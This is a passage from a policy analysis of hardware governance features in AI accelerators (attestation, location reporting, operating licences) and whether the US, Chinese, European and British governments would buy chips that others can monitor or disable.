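The formula assumes that a buyer who gets the switched-off version doesn't mind the unused circuits. Some buyers might doubt that the feature is off, or worry that a government could order the chipmaker to turn it on. A chipmaker with a reputation for selling controllable hardware could lose sales of every version, which would be a reason to make a physically separate chip or not to build the feature.

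Security flaws could make selling a single version more or less attractive. A flaw in a feature on every chip exposes every customer. But with two versions, the company has to test and distribute fixes twice, and it may neglect the less popular version.

A chipmaker may have reason to include the circuits in every chip because later mandates could require them. In 2026 the United States introduced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting Nvidia hardware abroad (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, 2026). A chipmaker that expects more such rules might reasonably pay $95 million for unused circuits if it could then comply through a firmware update. The formula leaves out the value of that flexibility because it compares costs in a single generation.

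Competition affects v because buyers can insist on a discount for an unwanted feature if another company sells a similar chip without it. They have less choice if supplies are short or their software works only on one company's chips. A dominant chipmaker can therefore impose more on buyers than its smaller competitors can, although its largest customers may respond by designing their own chips.

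### Attestation to the user

Nvidia already builds attestation into its recent data-centre GPUs because private buyers want it, so a mandate would give the company little extra reason to develop it. A mandate could matter more to a chipmaker that has not yet added attestation, especially since Caliptra provides a free root of trust to build on.

A mandate might do more to affect whether the firmware check is switched on. The check doesn't reduce performance as confidential mode does, and few buyers have a reason to dislike a result that only they receive. If v is zero or slightly higher, the formula implies that the chipmaker should sell every buyer one version with the check on. Confidential mode will probably remain optional, particularly for training.

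Many organisations still find attestation difficult to use. In IDC's survey, 84% cited problems validating it and 75% reported a shortage of skills, according to IT Brief New Zealand. IDC recommended investing in independent attestation services. If agencies paid for those services first, v would rise. The formula leaves out this effect because it holds v fixed.

### Location reporting

Most American private buyers gain little from telling an outside body where their GPUs are. A few might value reporting as protection against theft, but many would see some risk in it. The chipmaker can require reporting from one customer and not another, so keeping two versions costs almost nothing. A domestic purchasing mandate would therefore probably bring location reporting to agencies' GPUs and very few others.

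Exports are different because the chipmaker benefits. Nvidia now demands more than proof of location from foreign cloud companies. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia has told them to get at least 51% of their revenue from outside China, and quotes a warning that this "will definitely hurt business".

Suppose Nvidia sells a million GPUs to these companies, earns $10,000 on each, and has to cut the price by $500 because they dislike the reporting. The discount costs Nvidia $500 million, while losing permission to export would cost it $10 billion. Reporting is worth imposing if it lowers the chance of losing those exports by more than five percentage points. Some foreign buyers might welcome the reporting, because Ruiloba Portilla suggests they could use verified evidence to show that they comply with export controls.

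If a purchasing mandate funded independent timing servers, foreign cloud companies could use them too, but American private buyers would have no more reason than before to turn on reporting.

### Usage limits

An operating licence or a cap on cluster size makes a chip less useful to its buyer. If a licence problem stopped a $40,000 GPU for one day a year, the owner would lose 1/365 of its use, worth about $110 over the chip's life. That is slightly worse than the −$100 in the example, before counting the cost of an interrupted training run or the worry that somebody might refuse to renew the licence. Nvidia's A800 and H800 had a usage limit of sorts, the slower link, and only the market whose rules required it received it.

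Commercial licensing could make the circuits more common. CNAS notes that some chip companies already sell operating licences that let them deactivate certain features remotely. A chipmaker might build the same mechanism into every product so it could charge for optional functions. Agencies could then use the mechanism to enforce a government limit, while private buyers would receive it without the limit.

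The chipmaker would probably build more elaborate hardware only into the accelerators that agencies order, rather than also selling it to private buyers switched off. With the example's costs, a separate chip becomes cheaper than unused circuits once the feature costs more than about $30 per chip. Petrie and Aarne guessed that buyers would tolerate an added cost of 1–2% for a guarantee processor and its enclosure, which is $400–800 on a $40,000 GPU. Even at $400 each, leaving them unused in 4.75 million chips would waste $1.9 billion.

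## Would governments themselves buy chips that others can monitor or restrict?

Governments already buy chips that they can check themselves, but they are much less willing to buy chips that others can stop. In the United States, this reluctance is now official policy for military and intelligence AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs agencies to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can block, disable or degrade an AI system that their missions depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval.

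The rule covers what a supplier could do, so a promise not to do it isn't enough. Agencies are to enforce it through contract clauses or other means, and Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum to lead to new contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). As far as the law allows, agencies must also cancel contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year.

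Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, connect the rule to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to drop two contract terms that barred the use of its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. Given how strongly it reacted to those terms, the Pentagon is unlikely to accept chips that impose similar limits.

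### Who could stop the chip?

The memorandum counts chips and accelerators as part of the "AI technology stack". Anyone who can stop the accelerators can stop the AI that runs on them, so whether a governance mechanism is acceptable depends mainly on who controls it.

| Mechanism | Who could interrupt the agency's work? | Does it fit the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation that the agency checks itself | Only the agency | Yes |
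| Attestation that the chipmaker's service checks | The chipmaker, if the agency's software refuses to use chips that fail | Only if the agency can override the result |
| Location or metering reports to an outside body | Nobody | Yes, though the reports could reveal secrets |
| A speed or cluster limit fixed in the factory | Nobody after delivery | Probably, if the agency knew of the limit when it bought the chip |
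| An operating licence that the chipmaker renews | The chipmaker | Apparently not |
| An operating licence that the agency renews | Only the agency | Yes |

Even attestation can give a chipmaker power over an agency. Suppose an agency's scheduling software sends work only to GPUs that have passed a daily check by Nvidia's online service. If the service went down for two days, or Nvidia revoked the GPUs' certificates, the software would stop using GPUs that still worked. The agency can avoid this by running the verifier itself and deciding whether to stop using a GPU whose certificate has been revoked. It would still need Nvidia's signature on new firmware, but it could choose when to install an update.

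The memorandum's wording leaves some doubt about whether it allows vendor-held licences. On a strict reading, the government can approve only modifications, and no company may have the power to disable a system, even with approval. The White House's *Fact Sheet* applies the approval to disabling and degrading as well. On that reading, an agency could knowingly accept a chip that its maker can disable, although a commander would have little reason to accept one.

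Another federal body could hold the keys more easily. The memorandum's text would allow the Commerce Department to renew licences for the Pentagon's chips, because the department is neither a company nor an adversary. The fact sheet, however, rules out interference by any entity, "commercial or otherwise", without prior approval. If a civilian regulator asked for the keys, the Pentagon would probably insist on the fact sheet's broader wording.

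The memorandum also gives agencies a reason to want some of these mechanisms. It requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor them and take corrective action. Metering and an emergency stop would both help an agency meet that requirement, as long as the agency operated them.

### The policies that should follow

The memorandum ordered a series of more detailed documents. Three were due by 3 September 2026:

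- a policy on how agencies govern AI in national security systems, from the committee that oversees those systems and the White House budget office;
- a classified annex on sensitive national security issues;
- a roadmap for giving national security agencies enough advanced computing, including new high-security AI facilities.

By 3 October, defence and intelligence officials also had to give the White House a set of baseline security practices and standard methods for testing and verifying AI systems.

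Much of this may never become public. The annex is classified, and officials need to publish the test methods only "where appropriate". A chipmaker might therefore learn about a hardware requirement from a classified contract. Its private customers, such as banks, would not know to ask for the same feature, which would make spillover harder.

The roadmap is the best opportunity for attested accelerators, since new facilities need new chips and agencies can specify them before signing contracts. The baseline could also help the Pentagon write the rules that Section 1513 requires for its AI contractors. Another White House memo, NSPM-12, updates cybersecurity governance for national security systems (Edwards 2026, *Hemant Baidwan*), so it could also lead to hardware requirements.

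### The setting that Intel kept quiet

The US government has been linked to an exemption from an unpopular chip feature before. Intel's PC chipsets contain the Management Engine, a small separate processor that helps start the computer and can access almost all its data. Owners can't remove it completely, because the computer won't start without it. According to The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had called the engine a security hazard and demanded a way to disable it.

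In August 2017 security researchers discovered that Intel had already made a hidden setting that limits its Management Engine. Positive Technologies' *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode* describes the setting, which is named after the High Assurance Platform, a trusted-computing programme linked to the NSA. With the setting on, the engine starts the computer but doesn't launch its own main programs. Intel confirmed the connection and said that equipment makers had asked for the change because their customer was evaluating the government programme. It also said that it had done only limited testing of the setting and didn't officially support it.

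Dell later confirmed that it had been disabling the engine in the factory for selected customers, but it did not normally offer this to the public. Intel did not say in its answer how many government computers used the setting, and the engine was a management tool, not a governance mechanism. But the case shows how easily a chipmaker can satisfy a powerful customer without changing the chip.

A similar exemption for accelerators would undermine a purchasing mandate, because the exempt agencies are the buyers the mandate is supposed to bind. El Capitan, which serves the US nuclear-weapons laboratories, has about 44,500 of the 146,000 accelerators in the Energy Department's three largest machines. If the department exempted El Capitan on national security grounds, the mandate would lose 30% of the demand from those machines. Private customers would also have a good reason to ask for the same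 exemption.

### Networks that an outside verifier cannot reach

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House. AI chips on an isolated network can't send reports to a verifier on the internet or answer its pings.

Firmware checks can still work there. The agency can run the verifier inside the network and bring in the chipmaker's reference values and list of revoked certificates on approved storage devices. But revocations would reach the verifier late. If staff updated the list every 30 days, a GPU whose certificate the chipmaker revoked a day after an update would keep passing for another 29 days.

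It is harder to get evidence out of an intelligence agency, because each signed report identifies a particular chip and a full set would show how many accelerators the agency has. A regulator might have to accept a summary from an official with the right clearance, perhaps at the NSA, and so rely on the government's word about its own chips.

Timed location checks need a live connection to a timing server. An agency could put that server on a classified network, but outsiders couldn't confirm where it was. Physical inspection by cleared staff would be simpler.

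Renewing an operating licence does not require a live connection, since an officer can carry each renewal into the building. But if the licence lasts 90 days and a war keeps the officer from arriving, the chips stop working when the agency most needs them. The memorandum calls for a supply chain that "cannot be severed in times of conflict". An agency could keep several years of renewals in a safe, but the outside licensor would have no control over the chips during that time.

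### China asks Nvidia about backdoors

Other governments have the same worry about American chips. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator pointed out that US lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

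The regulator's statement did not identify a specific backdoor in the H20. A proposal in Congress that had not become law was enough to make China question a chip Nvidia was already selling. Ten days before the statement, China's Ministry of State Security had suggested that people in sensitive posts could use domestic chips to avoid foreign backdoors. In August, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, and warned most strongly against using it for government and national security work (Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025)).

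Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and opposed the idea of building them in. Its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. Nvidia published the post in both English and Chinese, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, so it was addressing both Washington and Beijing.

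Nvidia distinguished a kill switch from services such as "find my phone", which are optional software under the user's control. That distinction is weaker now that Nvidia makes foreign cloud companies run Fleet Intelligence. The companies know they are running this software, but they must accept it to keep buying GPUs, so they don't control it as a phone's owner does. A foreign government could still worry about what Nvidia might require next, even if Nvidia truthfully denies having a kill switch.

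### Captive demand for Chinese chips

China has since used its purchasing power to support rival products. Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025) reports that new data centres with any state funding had to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. Reuters' sources did not know whether the order applied to the whole country.

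The condition could reach far beyond government computers. Most Chinese data centres have had some state funding, and Reuters found that AI data-centre projects had received more than $100 billion since 2021. One company suspended a privately developed project in the north-west that was going to use Nvidia chips. Unlike a FedRAMP rule, the Chinese order depends on how a data centre is funded, so the owner can't avoid it by setting aside a small pool of domestic chips.

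China also approves specific products. In December 2025 it added domestic AI processors to its official procurement list for the first time, including chips from Huawei and Cambricon, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Adds Huawei, Cambricon AI Chips to Procurement List*. In May 2026, two state evaluation centres certified nine AI chips from seven Chinese companies as "secure and reliable" for three years (Li, 2026, *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List*). Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* describes the certificates as a de facto catalogue for government agencies and central state-owned companies. Cambricon was missing from the second list, but submission is voluntary, so it may not have failed the tests.

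*China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a draft five-year plan for a national network of AI data centres, in which local suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including the chips. Spending would average $59 billion a year, more than the entire cost of Amazon's programme of AI data centres for the US government.

Chinese chips made up 41% of the AI GPUs delivered in China in 2025, or 1.65 million of 4 million, according to Tom's Hardware. Purchasing rules explain only part of this share, because American export controls had also removed most of the legal competition. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, also points to energy subsidies for data centres that use less efficient domestic chips.

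China's rules have guaranteed sales for domestic chipmakers, but many private buyers evidently still prefer foreign chips when they can get them. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (Jeong, 2026), a Korean news report, cites an IFP estimate that Chinese AI companies get about 46% of their computing power from Nvidia chips. They rent roughly half of that abroad and get the rest from smuggled hardware.

American accelerators governed under a US mandate are therefore unlikely to sell to the Chinese state, however well they protect privacy. China's list could become a rival mandate. If the evaluation centres required attestation to a Chinese verifier, Huawei would have captive demand for its own governed chip, as Chinese security-chip makers did when China created an alternative to the TPM.

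### Europe and Britain want more control too

Friendly governments have less reason to fear a backdoor, but they depend on American suppliers and law. In November 2026 the United States began requiring foreign data centres to get permission before renting a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Alibaba warned that the new restrictions could affect its data-centre plans abroad (*Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026). Nvidia has told its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report that Jeong cites.

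Neither measure needed a special feature in the chip. Governed chips that need an operating licence would make a government's existing dependence on Nvidia considerably worse. Installed GPUs keep running for years after shipments halt, but an expired licence would stop them within weeks or months.

In 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had cut off services to the court, but the dispute strengthened calls for European governments to use suppliers outside American control.

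That October the European Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework, which it used to compare bidders for a cloud contract worth up to €180 million over six years. Control of the supply chain carries the most weight, at 20% of the score. To reach the highest level, a service must have no critical dependence on suppliers outside the EU. An AI cloud built on Nvidia GPUs would struggle to qualify for that level, and sending reports to the US Commerce Department would weaken its case.

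The Commission has also planned a Cloud and AI Development Act, which could set common European rules for public purchases of cloud services. The EU's supercomputing programme is funding European processors, including an AI chip from the Dutch company Axelera. Neither effort is likely to replace Nvidia's chips soon. In the meantime, European buyers could reasonably ask that a European body check the attestation reports from Nvidia's GPUs and that no foreign government receive those reports without permission.

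Britain has gone further than most governments by promising to buy hardware that companies are still developing. In November 2025 it offered up to £100 million as a "first customer" for British AI hardware that meets an agreed performance standard. This is an advance market commitment, which CNAS suggested for governed chips, but its purpose is to help British companies grow. At about $43,000 per chip, the full sum would buy roughly 3,000 top-end Nvidia GPUs, a little under half the number in Britain's two main public AI supercomputers.

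That is too little to influence Nvidia but could matter a great deal to a start-up, which has no product line to protect and could include a root of trust and metering from the beginning. Britain could also add some functions from the ARIA-funded flexHEG studies to its performance standard, though a demanding list might leave it with nothing to buy.

### Chips that several governments could accept

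The simplest solution is to give each buyer its own keys. The Pentagon would renew the licences for its accelerators, and the French defence ministry would renew those for its own. Caliptra already gives a machine's owner similar control over firmware updates. Giving buyers the keys satisfies NSPM-11 and would probably appeal to other governments, but it gives a rival no assurance, because a government can always renew its own licences.

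If the chipmaker published the design of the root of trust and the source code of its firmware, French or Indian engineers could look for hidden commands. They could also compile the code and check that its hash matches the one in the chip's attestation report. But they still couldn't be sure that the factory made the chip as designed. To check, they would have to buy chips at random, cut them open and examine the circuits, which is slow and destroys the chips. The rest of a modern GPU is proprietary, and a backdoor could be there instead.

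Another possibility is to divide control among several parties. Suppose n parties hold keys and the chip accepts a new licence only if k of them sign it. The number of parties that must refuse in order to block the licence is

n − k + 1

If a licence needs signatures from two of three parties, any two can block it but no single party can. If the key-holders were the Pentagon, the chipmaker and an allied government, the chipmaker and the ally could together stop the Pentagon's chips. NSPM-11 seems to forbid giving the chipmaker even that much power. The Pentagon could demand the right to renew alone, but then the licence would no longer limit it. Changing the number of required signatures doesn't remove the conflict, because a licence can bind a government only if someone else can refuse to sign.

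A better arrangement would require joint approval for changing the rules but not for running the chip. An accelerator might count its training operations under a rule set at delivery and keep working indefinitely. Outsiders could not stop it by withholding a signature, nor could any government secretly change what it counted. The flexHEG proposal includes this kind of joint approval. But governments might disagree about an update and leave an outdated rule in place, so urgent security fixes would need a faster route.

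Governments could also accept outside checks on civilian machines and exempt military ones. The United States has done this with its nuclear facilities since 1980, under an agreement that lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect civilian sites but excludes any with direct national security significance. For accelerators, public research supercomputers would be the easiest place to start, since their owners already publish how many chips they have and where they are. A rival government would still want to know how many accelerators were exempt, and an agency that considers that number secret would not disclose it.
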